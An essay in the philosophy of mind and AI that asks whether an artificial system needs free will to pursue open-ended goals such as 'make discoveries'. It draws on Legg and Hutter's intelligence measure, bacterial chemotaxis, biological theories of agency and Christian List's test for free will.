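# Intelligence, agency and free will, and whether a machine needs free will to pursue open-ended goals

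## What intelligence, agency and free will mean, and three kinds of open-ended goal

A healthy human adult seems to have intelligence, agency and free will. Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals or solve problems across many situations. Agency is the capacity to act toward goals, and free will is the capacity to choose among alternatives and control the action that follows. People seldom distinguish the three in everyday speech, since the person who works out how to get to the station is usually the person who decided to go. Many philosophers, however, hold that a creature, a patient or a machine might have one without another.

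The separation matters most for very open-ended goals. Suppose a laboratory gives an AI system a single instruction, "make discoveries", and then leaves it alone. For several weeks the system reads papers, lists possible experiments, runs some of them, drops an unproductive line of work and starts another. The system has certainly selected things, but it is harder to say whether it has chosen anything in the sense that the laboratory's director once chose to go into chemistry, and the answer depends on what the words mean.

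### Intelligence as success at goals

In *Universal Intelligence*, the computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007) looked for common ground among many psychologists' definitions of intelligence. Most describe an individual who deals with an environment, succeeds at something there, and copes with situations that nobody could have prepared for. Legg and Hutter then give their own definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

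To turn that sentence into a measure, they borrowed a set-up from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards. In each round, the agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward, a number that indicates how good the agent's situation is. In their example, someone tosses two coins, and before the coins settle the player guesses whether none, one or two will show heads. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is a dollar for a right guess and nothing for a wrong one. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time and each of the other results a quarter of the time, so the best policy is to guess "one" every time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will notice after some rounds and may change the guess.

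The measure adds up an agent's results over every environment of this kind:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ, π), summed over all environments μ in the set E

Legg and Hutter treat the agent, π, simply as a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, based on everything that has happened so far. An environment, μ, is a similar rule for the next observation and reward. V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1, which keeps the totals finite. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

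The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight. Each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight, so one that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much. Legg and Hutter defend this with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. An intelligent person asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, even though a more complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Under this weighting, a specialist such as IBM's chess computer Deep Blue has a very low Υ, because its V is very high in chess but low in nearly every other environment. A crude program that only keeps statistics on which actions have led to reward would have a higher Υ.

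*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and good decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor behind the weighting. The weighting is also hard to apply in practice because no program can compute K exactly. Legg and Veness concede in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that the definition does not easily yield a usable test.

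Neither problem concerns where the goal comes from, which is what matters here. Legg and Hutter considered building the goal into the agent but decided against it, because each agent would then have only one goal. They used a reward signal instead, which is part of what the environment sends the agent. In a narrow sense, every agent has the same fixed goal of collecting reward, but in a broader sense its goal is whatever the environment rewards. If someone changes the coin game so that wrong guesses earn the dollar, the agent has a new goal that it had no part in choosing, and the formula has no term for who chose it.

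Legg and Hutter admit that this model does not quite match real life. The pain of touching something hot arises inside the person, so a more accurate model would put a separate goal system between the agent and the world. They cannot allow an agent complete control over its own rewards, because a perfect agent would then give itself the maximum reward forever, which they compare to taking drugs. They are agnostic about free will. It would matter to their measure only to the extent that it affected performance, which they accept is possible.

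### Agency, and the difference between means and ends

Υ also leaves out how an agent works inside. Legg and Hutter accept that an impossibly large look-up table of ready-made answers would be intelligent if it did well in enough environments. For agency, the inner workings do matter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, the standard view in philosophy explains action in terms of intention and holds that the agent's own mental states cause it. For example, a woman takes an umbrella because she wants to stay dry and believes that it will rain. The same entry allows that beings incapable of intentional action may show genuine agency, so the standard view may be too strict. A less demanding definition is that agency is the capacity to act toward goals on the basis of states that represent the world and those goals. The woman meets this definition, and a delivery robot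 with a map and a destination arguably does too, but a stone rolling downhill does not.

Computer scientists use the word more loosely. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) find no accepted definition of an "AI agent" and compare two companies' definitions. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic describes language models "maintaining control over how they accomplish tasks". Both definitions let the system decide how to do a task, but neither requires it to choose the task. Lassiter and Bent's own scheme lists autonomy, the capacity to operate without outside guidance, separately from goal-directed behaviour, which includes forming objectives as well as achieving them. A system could therefore work for weeks without help on an objective it had no part in choosing.

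A final goal is what an agent pursues for its own sake, and a subgoal is what it pursues only because it helps with something else. When the laboratory's system decides to buy a reagent, buying it is a subgoal. Self-directed choice means choosing which goals to have or pursue, as distinct from choosing the means to a given goal.

Some of the most influential accounts of free will do not require people to choose their final goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) recounts Aristotle's view that a mature human being deliberates about the available means to an end. Thomas Aquinas went further, holding that nature directs human beings toward certain general ends, above all what seems good to them, and that nobody chooses those ends. People are free to choose the means, because nature does not fix the will on any particular way of reaching those ends. On Aquinas's account,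 an agent with an unchosen final goal could still have free will.

### One cup of tea and three views of free will

In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, the philosopher Christian List starts by defining free will as an agent's capacity to choose and control its own actions, a definition most parties to the debate could accept. His everyday example is having tea rather than coffee in the morning. Suppose a woman has tea, and determinism is true, meaning that the past and the laws of nature together allow only one future. Then the state of the universe at the Big Bang already guaranteed that she would have tea. Did she choose it freely?

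Compatibilists say that she may well have chosen tea freely. They hold that free will can exist even if earlier events determine every later one, but they disagree about what else it requires. Older compatibilists such as Hobbes and Hume thought it enough that she would have had coffee if she had preferred it. That test is too permissive, because someone can pass it while being unable to make the other choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Luke, an agoraphobic who cannot even choose to go outside, although he would go out if he chose to. Later compatibilists therefore look at how the choice comes about. Some say the choice of tea is free if the process behind it responds to reasons, so that the same deliberation could have led to coffee if her doctor had warned her off tea. Others require that she identify with her motive, as she would not with a craving she wanted to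 be rid of.

Many compatibilists go further and deny that she needed a real alternative at all. They draw on thought experiments by Harry Frankfurt. In a version adapted to her case, a surgeon has secretly put a device in her brain that will make her pick tea if she shows any inclination toward coffee. She picks tea unprompted, so the device does nothing. She could not have chosen coffee, yet the choice looks like her own. Philosophers still argue over whether such cases succeed.

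Libertarians, whose name has nothing to do with the political movement, usually do think an open alternative matters. Timpe (2018), in *Leeway vs. Sourcehood Conceptions of Free Will*, gives the usual definition, on which libertarians believe that free will is incompatible with determinism and that people have it. On the usual libertarian view, the woman chose tea freely only if she could have chosen coffee with everything up to that moment exactly as it was, including her thirst, her tastes, the state of her brain and the laws of nature. If determinism is true, that condition never holds. She must also be the source of the choice, so an undetermined outcome is not enough by itself. Some libertarians say that her reasons cause the choice without making it inevitable. Others say that she causes it herself, and that this is something more than her reasons causing it.

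Free-will sceptics think that nobody has the free will that moral responsibility would require, and some think so whether or not determinism is true. Galen Strawson argues that the woman took tea because of how she is mentally. To be ultimately responsible for taking it, she would have to be responsible for being that way, which means having chosen to be that way, for reasons. But then she must also have chosen to be the sort of person whom those reasons move, and so on, in an endless series of choices that no one can complete. A sceptic can still accept that she weighed the options, preferred tea and got what she wanted. Strawson (2011), in *Free will*, also grants that many people keep the conviction of absolute responsibility despite every philosophical argument against it.

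Consciousness, in the sense of having experiences, is not part of any of these definitions. List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, treats free will in machines as a separate question from sentience, and his conditions for free will are agency, alternatives and causal control. People may still link free will to consciousness in ordinary use. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, a critique of List, cites a 2015 study by Shepherd in which people ascribed free will to robots only if they presumed the robots conscious. This is evidence of how people apply the term, but they could be mistaken. Moral responsibility is more closely tied to free will, and some philosophers define free will as the strongest kind of control that responsibility requires. But responsibility also has conditions of knowledge, as an earlier entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia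 of Philosophy (2018) points out. Someone who serves tea to a guest and could not have known about the guest's allergy may choose freely and deserve no blame.

### Unlimited, underspecified and self-renewing goals

"Open-ended" can mean at least three different things. Some goals are open-ended because they are unlimited, so no achievement completes them. A machine with the goal of making as many paper clips as possible can always make one more. Legg and Hutter describe a simpler example, an environment that rewards the agent whenever it switches between "up" and "down", with the available reward halving every turn. The agent can always gain a little more. The goal is still clear, and a program can pursue it optimally by remembering its last move and always making the other one.

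An underspecified goal may have an end, but whoever pursues it must decide what counts as reaching it. If two gardeners are told to make a garden nicer, one might plant roses while the other lets the grass grow for the butterflies. Each has decided what "nicer" means as well as how to achieve it. The coin game doesn't require this decision, because its goal is reached when the dollar arrives.

Another kind of open-ended goal is a series of self-renewing goals, in which the pursuer keeps setting its own next goal. A retired engineer restores a clock, takes up Portuguese when the clock is running, and then decides to walk the coast. Each project has a clear finish, and nobody else chooses the next one. In an abstract carried by Neuroscience News, Frank Martela and colleagues describe AI agents built on language models as similarly creating their own goals, breaking them into plans and refining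 their tactics as results come in. Such a series may still serve a fixed final goal. If the engineer only wants to keep busy, the projects are subgoals, and the choice among them is a choice of means.

"Make discoveries" can be open-ended in all three ways. No number of discoveries finishes the job, the instruction does not define what counts as one, and each result may suggest what to look for next. The laboratory's system might therefore need free will for one part of its assignment and not for another.

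## Bacteria and the view that only living things have goals of their own

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* has no nerve cells and can barely steer, yet it finds food. Each cell has six to eight flagella, rigid filaments that it rotates like corkscrews. *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria* describes how counterclockwise rotation draws the flagella into a bundle that pushes the cell along a fairly straight path, called a run. When the flagella rotate clockwise, the bundle separates and the cell tumbles on the spot, which leaves it pointing in a new direction. On average, a run lasts about a second and covers 35 micrometres, and a tumble lasts about a tenth of a second.

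With nothing else to guide it, the cell would wander at random. According to *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli*, some cells find their way by comparing the concentration of a chemical at their front and back, but *E. coli* compares concentrations over time. If the concentration of an attractant such as glucose rises as the cell swims, its runs tend to last longer. The tumbles stay random, but the cell spends more time travelling toward the attractant than away from it. Chemotaxis is the name for this movement along a chemical gradient.

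To compare concentrations over time, a bacterium needs a memory. *Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* describes the chemistry behind it. When an attractant binds to receptors on the cell's surface, an enzyme inside the cell becomes less active and produces less of the signal that triggers tumbling, so the run continues. Meanwhile, two other enzymes add small chemical tags, called methyl groups, to the receptors and remove them. The tagging adjusts with a delay, so it reflects the concentration a few seconds earlier. Many models assumed that each tumble erases this memory, but Chatterjee, Azeredo da Silveira and Kafri (2011) point out in *Chemotaxis when Bacteria Remember* that experiments do not support this assumption. *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* notes that the method works in both weak and strong concentrations because the cell responds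 to change.

### Why the bacterium and not the thermostat

A thermostat also measures something, compares it with a standard and acts on the difference. If agency requires states that represent the world and the goal, the thermostat may even be the better candidate, because the position of its dial represents the target temperature, while nothing in the bacterium obviously represents "plenty of sugar". Philosophers who grant a goal to the bacterium but not to the thermostat therefore need another ground, usually where the standard comes from. A householder sets the thermostat's dial, and the thermostat is not harmed if the house freezes, whereas a bacterium that keeps failing to find food will die.

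Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), used this difference to define agency by three conditions. First, an agent must be an individual that separates itself from its surroundings. A cell does this by making its own membrane, but a gas in a container does not, because only the container holds it together. Second, the agent must be an active source of what happens between it and its surroundings. A kitten warmed by its mother does not meet this condition, because the mother is the one acting, even though the kitten benefits. Third, the agent's activity must be guided by a norm of its own, which it can meet or fail to meet. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from that person's body, but they are not actions because they serve no norm.

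The second condition is harder to state than it looks. A bird gliding on the wind spends very little energy, and someone who dives off a cliff falls much as someone who slips does. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore ask whether the system changes the terms on which it and its surroundings affect each other:

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

S is the state of the agent, E is the state of its environment, and Q is the set of conditions that govern how each affects the other. The first two lines treat the agent and environment alike, but in the third, the agent's state alters p, a part of Q, for some period T. The diver's leg muscles change her situation from standing on rock to falling freely, and after that gravity mostly determines her motion.

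The norm comes from the cell's need to maintain itself. In a living cell, chemical reactions make the membrane and the enzymes, which in turn keep the reactions going, and each process would run down without the others. Some conditions are therefore good or bad for the cell regardless of any observer. On the full definition, an agent is a self-sustaining organisation of this kind that adjusts its exchange with its surroundings in ways that help sustain it. A bacterium whose chemotaxis depends on its metabolism meets all three conditions. The receptor system described above fits less well, because it detects that a molecule has bound to the cell, not that the cell has fed. Barandiaran and colleagues leave open how to treat behaviour that helps an organism but runs independently of the rest of it, as a reflex does.

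They consider life sufficient for agency but do not claim it is necessary, since something without a metabolism might sustain itself in another way. Others restrict agency to living things. *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* defines agency as an organism's autonomous activity to maintain its life functions, which excludes machines. Jaeger (2023) argues that living systems can set their own goals because they manufacture themselves, while algorithms work toward targets that come from outside.

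### How much freedom a cell has

The biologist Keith Farnsworth applies the argument to free will in *Can a Robot Have Free Will?* (2017). He holds that free will requires a self, more than one real option, and an internal way of choosing that is not random. To choose, the system must use a model of itself to predict where each option leads, then rank the results by a goal that it generates internally. These conditions are stricter than List's, which are agency, alternatives and causal control, mainly because of what Farnsworth means by a self.

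For Farnsworth, a self must be a "Kantian whole", a system whose parts exist only because the whole does. His model is a set of chemical reactions that can build all its molecules, including the catalysts it needs, from raw materials. A Mars rover fails this test because people gathered its materials, assembled it and programmed its goal. Farnsworth regards such a robot as an extension of its makers, like a very sophisticated hammer.

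*E. coli* passes the test of selfhood but has little freedom. Farnsworth counts how many levels of goal a system controls from within, and the bacterium's swimming system has one. It works toward a higher concentration, and evolution fixed both the threshold for when it tumbles and the setting for how long. If the cell could adjust these according to a plan it made itself, it would have two levels, which is where Farnsworth places "deep" free will. He thinks most or all vertebrates probably reach that point. But no creature, including a human, can choose its highest goal, because that would require a still higher one. The highest goal has to come from natural selection, design or chance.

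That concession weakens the case against the rover. If evolution can supply a person's highest goal without making the person a tool of evolution, it isn't obvious why the rover's goal can't be its own just because an engineer supplied it. Farnsworth can answer that the person's body goes on building itself and the rover's doesn't. That difference is real, but it concerns how the body came about and keeps going, and a further argument is needed to show that it bears on whose goal it is.

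The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell reaches a similar view of life in *Free Agents* (2023). Publishers Weekly's review quotes him as calling agency "the defining feature of life itself". *Can evolution explain free will?* (Mitchell, 2023), which summarises the book's argument, begins with systems organised so that they persist. Selection favours those that persist well, and Mitchell thinks purpose first appears here. Organisms that can sense and move then act for reasons, and nervous systems let animals learn and predict further ahead. Human beings can also reason about their reasons, so they can reconsider what they want and change their minds.

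Mitchell also denies that physics fixes a single future. He argues that quantum indeterminacy leaves room for a system's organisation to affect what happens. Potter and Mitchell (2022), in *Naturalising Agent Causation*, list eight criteria for treating a whole organism, and not just its parts, as a cause, including persistence and activity that starts within the organism. A compatibilist could accept most of this evolutionary account without accepting indeterminism. On either view, a bacterium acts when it swims toward sugar, but it cannot examine its reasons for doing so and decide to do something else.

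### Are an AI system's subgoals borrowed?

*Do AI agents have minds?*, an essay dated November 2026, argues that an AI's subgoals mean nothing apart from the human goals behind them. A football match illustrates the argument. A midfielder passes sideways to keep possession, and her team keeps possession in order to score. A ball crossing a line counts as scoring only because people have agreed that it does, and scoring matters because the players want to win. Without people, there would only be a ball rolling over grass. On this view, when an AI agent searches a database in order to write a report, the search is like the pass, and only the person who asked for the report wants anything from it.

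The comparison also creates a difficulty for the argument. The midfielder did not write the rules or choose the tactics, and she may be playing mainly for her wages, but we would still say she has a goal when she shoots. An aim can come from other people and still become hers. A defender of the argument would reply that she pursues the aim because of wants of her own, such as wanting to be paid or to play well, whereas an AI agent pursues its task only because someone else wants it done.

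That reply moves the argument from where the subgoals came from to a separate question, whether anything is at stake for the system. Suppose the person who asked for the report forgets about it. The agent goes on searching, and when one database is unavailable it tries another. To predict its next step, we still need to know what it is working toward, and knowing what the person wants now doesn't help. The goal therefore guides behaviour from inside the system, even if the system loses nothing by failing. "Mean nothing" is too strong if it is meant to deny this guidance, though it may be right that the system has no stake in the outcome.

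### A robot that has to find its own power

Upkeep is supposed to give a system the stake in its own activity that machines lack, so a useful test is a robot that does some of its own upkeep. It might roam an office building and look for a socket whenever its battery runs low. Its charge powers the computer, the computer controls the wheels, and the wheels carry it to the next charge. Each of these processes would stop without the others, and the search for sockets keeps them all going. Read literally, the definition in *Defining Agency* might count this loop of activity as an agent, though a very minimal one.

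Barandiaran and colleagues could object that an engineer wrote the robot's rule about low batteries, since they refuse to treat systems that only satisfy norms imposed from outside as models of agency. Yet a flat battery stops the robot whatever the engineer wrote, just as starvation stops a bacterium whatever its evolutionary history. A more important difference is that the robot's activity depends on its success in recharging, but its body does not. It can sit in a corridor with a flat battery for a month and resume when someone plugs it in, whereas a starved cell loses the organisation that made it a cell. Farnsworth would reject the robot for a simpler reason, which is that it did not build itself and still depends on people for its parts and program.

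Upkeep is also unlikely to be the only source of goals. Farnsworth himself takes the overall goal of a single-celled organism to be maximising its cell count, through both survival and reproduction. Human goals can be even further removed from upkeep. A hunger striker pursues a goal at the direct expense of her body, and it would be odd to call that goal less her own than her desire to eat.

Barandiaran and colleagues can account for the hunger striker's case because they allow norms to arise from habits and other self-sustaining patterns of behaviour. But if a self-sustaining habit can ground a goal, a self-sustaining pattern in a machine might do so too, and we could find out only by examining the machine closely. If upkeep means biological survival alone, the account excludes machines but no longer explains the hunger striker. Barandiaran's later *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (2025)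 traces agency from self-maintaining protocells up to human autonomy. In *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, Barrett finds a "problematic ambiguity" in how the enactive tradition, to which this account belongs, defines value and normativity.

### Defences of machine agency

Some recent defences of machine agency do not require an agent to maintain itself. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper updated in July 2026, treat agency as a profile of seven capacities that come in degrees: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning with self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy, which is the ability to use the other six without outside control. A sponge larva has a limited profile. It cannot plan, but it swims toward light, dodges threats and finds a place to anchor on a reef. A robotic vacuum cleaner that learns a map of a room and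 starts itself up to check for dust also has a limited profile. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny either of them some claim to agency.

Chai and Railton concede that, as the charge of borrowing assumes, people mostly set the goals of AI systems for now, and the systems are free only to form subgoals and carry out plans. But they do not think that agency as such requires someone else to set the goal. Animals revise their final goals as well as their plans, which makes them more flexible. Hard-wired responses require less thought but suit only recurrent circumstances. On this view, AI systems' dependence on human goals could change.

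In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) start from belief and desire, asking whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have internal states that represent the world and dispositions to act. They argue that these models satisfy key conditions of several philosophical theories of representation. This argument bears directly on whether the models meet the definition of agency used here, which applies regardless of who supplied the goal, but it doesn't establish that they have a full mind. *Does AI Have a Mind?* (2025), an HKU Bulletin article on Goldstein's work, answers "No, not yet."

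The biological account explains well why failure is bad for a bacterium and not for a thermostat. But it does not show that a system can have goals only if failure is bad for it. An AI agent may therefore have goals in the sense that matters for predicting what it does, without failure being bad for it as it is for a living thing.

### Goals with very little intelligence

It is safer to describe *E. coli* as having goals with very little intelligence than as having goals with none, though this depends on how low a score counts as none. Legg and Hutter's measure adds up success over many environments, and *E. coli* would score above zero because its search method works across a wide range of sugar concentrations. TIME reports that research from the biologist Michael Levin's laboratory provides some evidence of intelligent behaviour even in very simple biological and computational systems.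 But the cell's swimming system does not let it plan a route or invent a new way of searching, and its memory of the sugar lasts only seconds.

Mitchell judges intelligent behaviour by how well it serves an agent's goals. This standard suits a creature that has goals long before it has much intelligence. He expects artificial general intelligence to need something similar, and thinks it may have to be acquired through agency, by robots or by software that acts in simulated worlds and learns from the results.

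The bacterium's goal of staying alive is also open-ended in one respect, because it is never finished. The cell pursues this goal even though it did not choose it and cannot exchange it for another. But the cell does not reason, so its example does not show whether a system that reasons well could pursue an open-ended goal under the same conditions.

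## A chess computer and List's test for free will

A chess computer, unlike a bacterium, compares possible moves before making one. In Christian List's simplified description, the computer scores every legal move in the current position and plays the one with the highest score. The scoring rule, or objective function, encodes its goal. The computer did not choose that goal and can pursue it only on a chessboard, but within the game it works out what to do. List uses this machine as a hard case in *Can AI systems have free will?*, a paper for the journal *Synthese* that sets out a test for free will in artificial systems.

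### Three conditions

List's first condition for free will is intentional agency, which means acting toward goals on the basis of beliefs and desires. In his definitions, a belief represents how things are, and a desire represents a state to bring about or ranks several such states. Neither definition mentions feelings. The second condition is alternative possibilities, which means the agent could take more than one course of action. The third is causal control, which means the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

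List explains causal control with a committee vote. He intends to vote yes, and he raises his arm. For the intention to control the action, two conditional statements must be true:

1. If he did not have the intention, he would not raise his arm.
2. If he had the intention in other similar circumstances, he would also raise his arm.

The exact state of his brain does worse on the first of these. If that precise pattern of firing neurons had been absent, a slightly different one might have realised the same intention, and his arm would still have gone up. List concludes that the intention explains the action better than the neurons do.

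The three conditions are meant to match ordinary judgments. Courts treat a planned crime differently from harm done by a sleepwalker, and judges do not ask whether the planner could have broken the laws of nature or controlled everything that shaped his character.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose work inspired List's paper, did not always treat having alternatives as necessary for free will. His example was Martin Luther, who reportedly said "Here I stand; I can do no other" when he refused to renounce his criticism of the Church. Dennett regarded this as a free choice even though Luther apparently could not have acted otherwise. List thinks Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do.

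### Dennett's stance and List's change to it

List adapts Dennett's intentional stance, the practice of predicting a system's behavior by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, to test whether a machine meets these conditions. He illustrates the stance's usefulness with an example in which he asks one taxi driver to take him to Victoria Station and, the next day, asks another to take him to King's Cross. A purely physical account would have to follow the events in each driver's brain and body and in each car, and even then it would hardly show what the two rides had in common. The intentional explanation is simply that each driver understood where List wanted to go and meant to take him there.

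For Dennett, success of this kind is enough to make something an agent, because anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance is, by definition, an intentional system". List worries that this makes agency depend too much on the observer. He treats a successful intentional explanation as evidence that the system really is an agent, much as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but isn't the ability itself. Physicists reason similarly when they infer that gravity is real from how well it explains the behaviour of physical systems.

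List then extends the method from agency to free will by asking whether there are good explanatory reasons to see a system as an agent that has alternatives and controls what it does. In his view, treating a system as an agent already involves treating it as having alternatives. A political scientist who explains why someone voted for one party assumes that the voter compared the parties, chose one and could have picked another. Questions about machines often have the same form, as when investigators ask why a self-driving car drove through a junction rather than stopping.

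Some critics doubt that language models have beliefs, because a model may answer the same question inconsistently when the prompt changes. List follows Levinstein and Herrmann (2025), who consider this largely an empirical matter. Even if training rewards a model only for predicting text, internal states that represent the world accurately could help it predict. List leaves open whether any current system has free will, but Frank Martela has used the same three conditions to argue that some already do.

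### The verdict on the thermostat and the chess computer

A thermostat can easily be described as an agent that "believes" the room is too cold, "desires" a temperature of 20 degrees and "chooses" to turn on the heating. The chess computer fits the description of an agent better, because it has a list of legal moves and ranks them. It even seems to satisfy the two conditional statements about control. If the program had not scored a knight move highest, it would not have played that move, and in other positions where a knight move scores highest, it plays that move. If a programmer reverses the scoring to favour losing, the computer's play changes accordingly.

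List nevertheless denies that either device has free will. He ascribes free will only where viewing a system as a choice-making agent is "explanatorily clearly superior" to not doing so. A sensor, a threshold and a switch explain the thermostat completely. For the chess computer, List treats each board position as a state and describes a fixed rule that takes each state to exactly one next state. This description mentions no beliefs, options or choices, yet he thinks it explains the computer's play equally well.

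The verdict does not depend on whether the computer is predictable. List's friends can predict that he will order a soft drink, because he dislikes alcohol, but he still chooses it. The fact that the program is deterministic does not settle the matter either, because of how List accounts for alternatives.

The argument is stronger for the thermostat than for the chess computer. Nobody could write out the chess computer's fixed rule as a table, because chess has far too many positions. The practical way to state the rule is "play the move that scores highest", which brings back the objective function. List notes in a footnote that someone might therefore say the description still uses the language of choice. A defender of List could reply that a score is not a desire. Physicists describe a soap film as settling into the shape with the smallest area, and nobody thinks the film wants anything.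 But the film does not generate and compare other shapes the way the chess computer does with moves.

The result also depends on how strict the test is. In a 2024 draft of the paper, List asked whether it was "explanatorily indispensable" to view a system as a chooser. In the final version, he asks more loosely for good explanatory reasons, and "clearly superior" seems to fall between the two. The computer's opponent has a good reason to assume that it is trying to win, because that helps her anticipate its next move. The computer might therefore pass the loosest version of the test, although it fails the strictest.

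Whichever version is right, the computer reasons toward a goal without self-directed choice, because nothing in its program lets it decide to stop trying to win. But winning at chess is not an open-ended goal, since the rules define exactly what counts as a win and the game ends at checkmate.

### How two moves can both be open

If determinism is true, a human player's moves follow from earlier physical states as surely as the computer's do, so List has to explain how she can have alternatives. In *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, List (2012) distinguishes what is possible for a physical system from what is possible for an agent. He does not accept the easier compatibilist answer that the player has a general ability to do something else. A pianist who is generally able to play a Beethoven sonata flawlessly may still be unable to play it well at an audition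 where she freezes.

Suppose the player can capture a bishop, which we can call move X, or castle, which we can call move Y. A psychologist might describe her by saying that she knows the position, wants to win and leans toward the capture. Call this agent-level state A. Many exact arrangements of her neurons would fit the description. Take two of them, a1 and a2, which differ only in the timing of a few signals. The laws of physics lead with certainty from a1 to X and from a2 to Y:

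a1 → X

a2 → Y

σ(a1) = σ(a2) = A

The function σ (sigma) maps each physical state to the single agent-level state it realises. Several physical states can realise the same agent-level state.

List defines determinism in terms of histories, which are sequences of states over time. A system is deterministic if any two of its possible histories that match up to some time also match from then on. The physical histories "a1, then X" and "a2, then Y" pass this test because they differ from the start. At the agent level, a1 and a2 are the same state, A, so the histories become "A, then X" and "A, then Y", which match until the player moves and then differ. Her behaviour is therefore deterministic at the physical level and indeterministic at the agent level.

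An action is possible for an agent at time t if she performs it in at least one possible history that matches the actual one up to t. The player can capture or castle relative to A, but can only capture relative to a1.

The example shows that agent-level alternatives are consistent with physical determinism, but not that people have them. If every arrangement of neurons that fitted A led to the capture, only the capture would be open. List's evidence for real alternatives comes from the human sciences, which explain people's behaviour by attributing options to them. He accepts that a successful deterministic theory of psychology would refute free will in his sense, but he thinks such a theory is unlikely because factors such as genes and upbringing usually account for only part of the variation in people's behaviour.

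The player might object that if her neurons were in state a1, she was never going to castle, so calling the move open only reflects ignorance about her brain. List replies that this repeats what he has already granted, that the physical level is deterministic. What she can do is a question about her capacities as an agent. When people say that Brutus could have chosen not to murder Caesar, they normally have those capacities in mind, not the complete physical history of the world up to the murder.

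This approach could avoid a problem with other compatibilist views. According to *No easy compatibilism*, compatibilists who defend the ability to do otherwise have had to deny that the past or the laws of nature are fixed, which many philosophers find unacceptable. But List's alternative is controversial. In *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, Gebharter (2019) builds a simple probabilistic model from assumptions he thinks List is committed to. He argues that physical determinism does rule out doing otherwise at the agent level in this model.

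A libertarian can also reject List's question and ask whether the player could have castled from state a1 itself. List has found a consistent sense in which both moves are open, but a libertarian need not agree that this is enough for free will.

### Does a roulette wheel have alternatives?

Suppose a roulette wheel is spinning and the ball has been released. The exact speeds and positions may determine where the ball lands, but many different exact states fit the description "the wheel is spinning and the ball is on its way". Some lead to red and others to black. If a1 and a2 are one of each, the reasoning in the chess example applies in the same way, and both colours are open relative to the less detailed description.

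List's account need not imply that the wheel has free will. In *Agential possibilities*, List (2023) says that agency requires forks among which an agent can choose, as opposed to different possible outcomes of a random process. The wheel does not represent or rank red and black, so neither colour is an option for it.

The same distinction helps with the worry that, if state A left both moves open, the player's capture might be a matter of chance. List answers that an action can be hers if she endorses it and chooses it on that basis, another action was possible, and her intention made the difference to what she did. Unlike the wheel, the player leaned toward the capture, formed the intention to make it and acted on that intention.

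This answer works, but it changes what the argument about levels can show. The diagram of a1 and a2 applies equally to chance and choice. A fork counts as an option only when the best explanation treats it as something an agent could choose. A machine that passes the test for intentional agency is therefore unlikely to fail for lack of alternatives. The result depends mostly on how explanations that mention agents compare with explanations that do not.

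### Complexity and interpretability

List says that if an AI system were so complex that non-intentional explanations became infeasible in practice, ascribing free will to it could be warranted, as it is with people. This seems to make free will depend on how hard a system is to explain. Suppose engineers replace the chess computer's readable scoring rule with an enormous neural network trained to play exactly the same moves. The goal and the legal moves stay the same, but the engineers can no longer follow how the program works. That change alone might alter whether List would ascribe free will to the computer.

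List could reply that the network still has a simple description without beliefs or choices, because a fixed rule assigns one move to each position. But that reply would deny free will to every deterministic program, since they all have such a description. If he requires an explanation that people can use, the original chess computer becomes a candidate for free will again, because nobody can write out its table of positions.

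A more promising reply would be that intentional explanations differ in how much behaviour they cover. A taxi driver's intention to reach Victoria explains why she turns, brakes and takes a detour around roadworks. "It wants to win" explains only what the chess computer does in one game, and the scoring rule explains that too. If an AI system booked trains, wrote letters and repaired its own code to organise a conference, that goal would connect actions that otherwise had little in common.

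On this interpretation, free will depends on whether beliefs and goals explain a wide range of a system's behaviour. Complexity alone is not enough. The weather is very complex, but attributing goals to it does not improve forecasts. The range of behaviour explained is close to what Legg and Hutter measure as intelligence, so free will on List's test is not fully separate from intelligence. The two can still differ, because Legg and Hutter's giant look-up table could score well on their measure even though its operation has a simple mechanical explanation, which is that it finds the right entry and gives the stored answer. List also allows free will to come in degrees, since a system's agency, range of options and control can each vary.

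Interpretability, the study of how AI models work inside, could weaken or strengthen the case that a model has free will. If researchers found a few mechanical rules that explained everything a system did, they would have less reason to view it as a chooser. If they instead found stable states that represented its surroundings and its goal, and showed that changing those states changed its actions as expected, this would support the idea that the system had causal control. List cites Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), who found individual neurons in language models that reliably encode coordinates in space and time. He also argues that the demand for AI systems whose decisions people can understand gives designers a reason to build in stable states that function like beliefs and goals.

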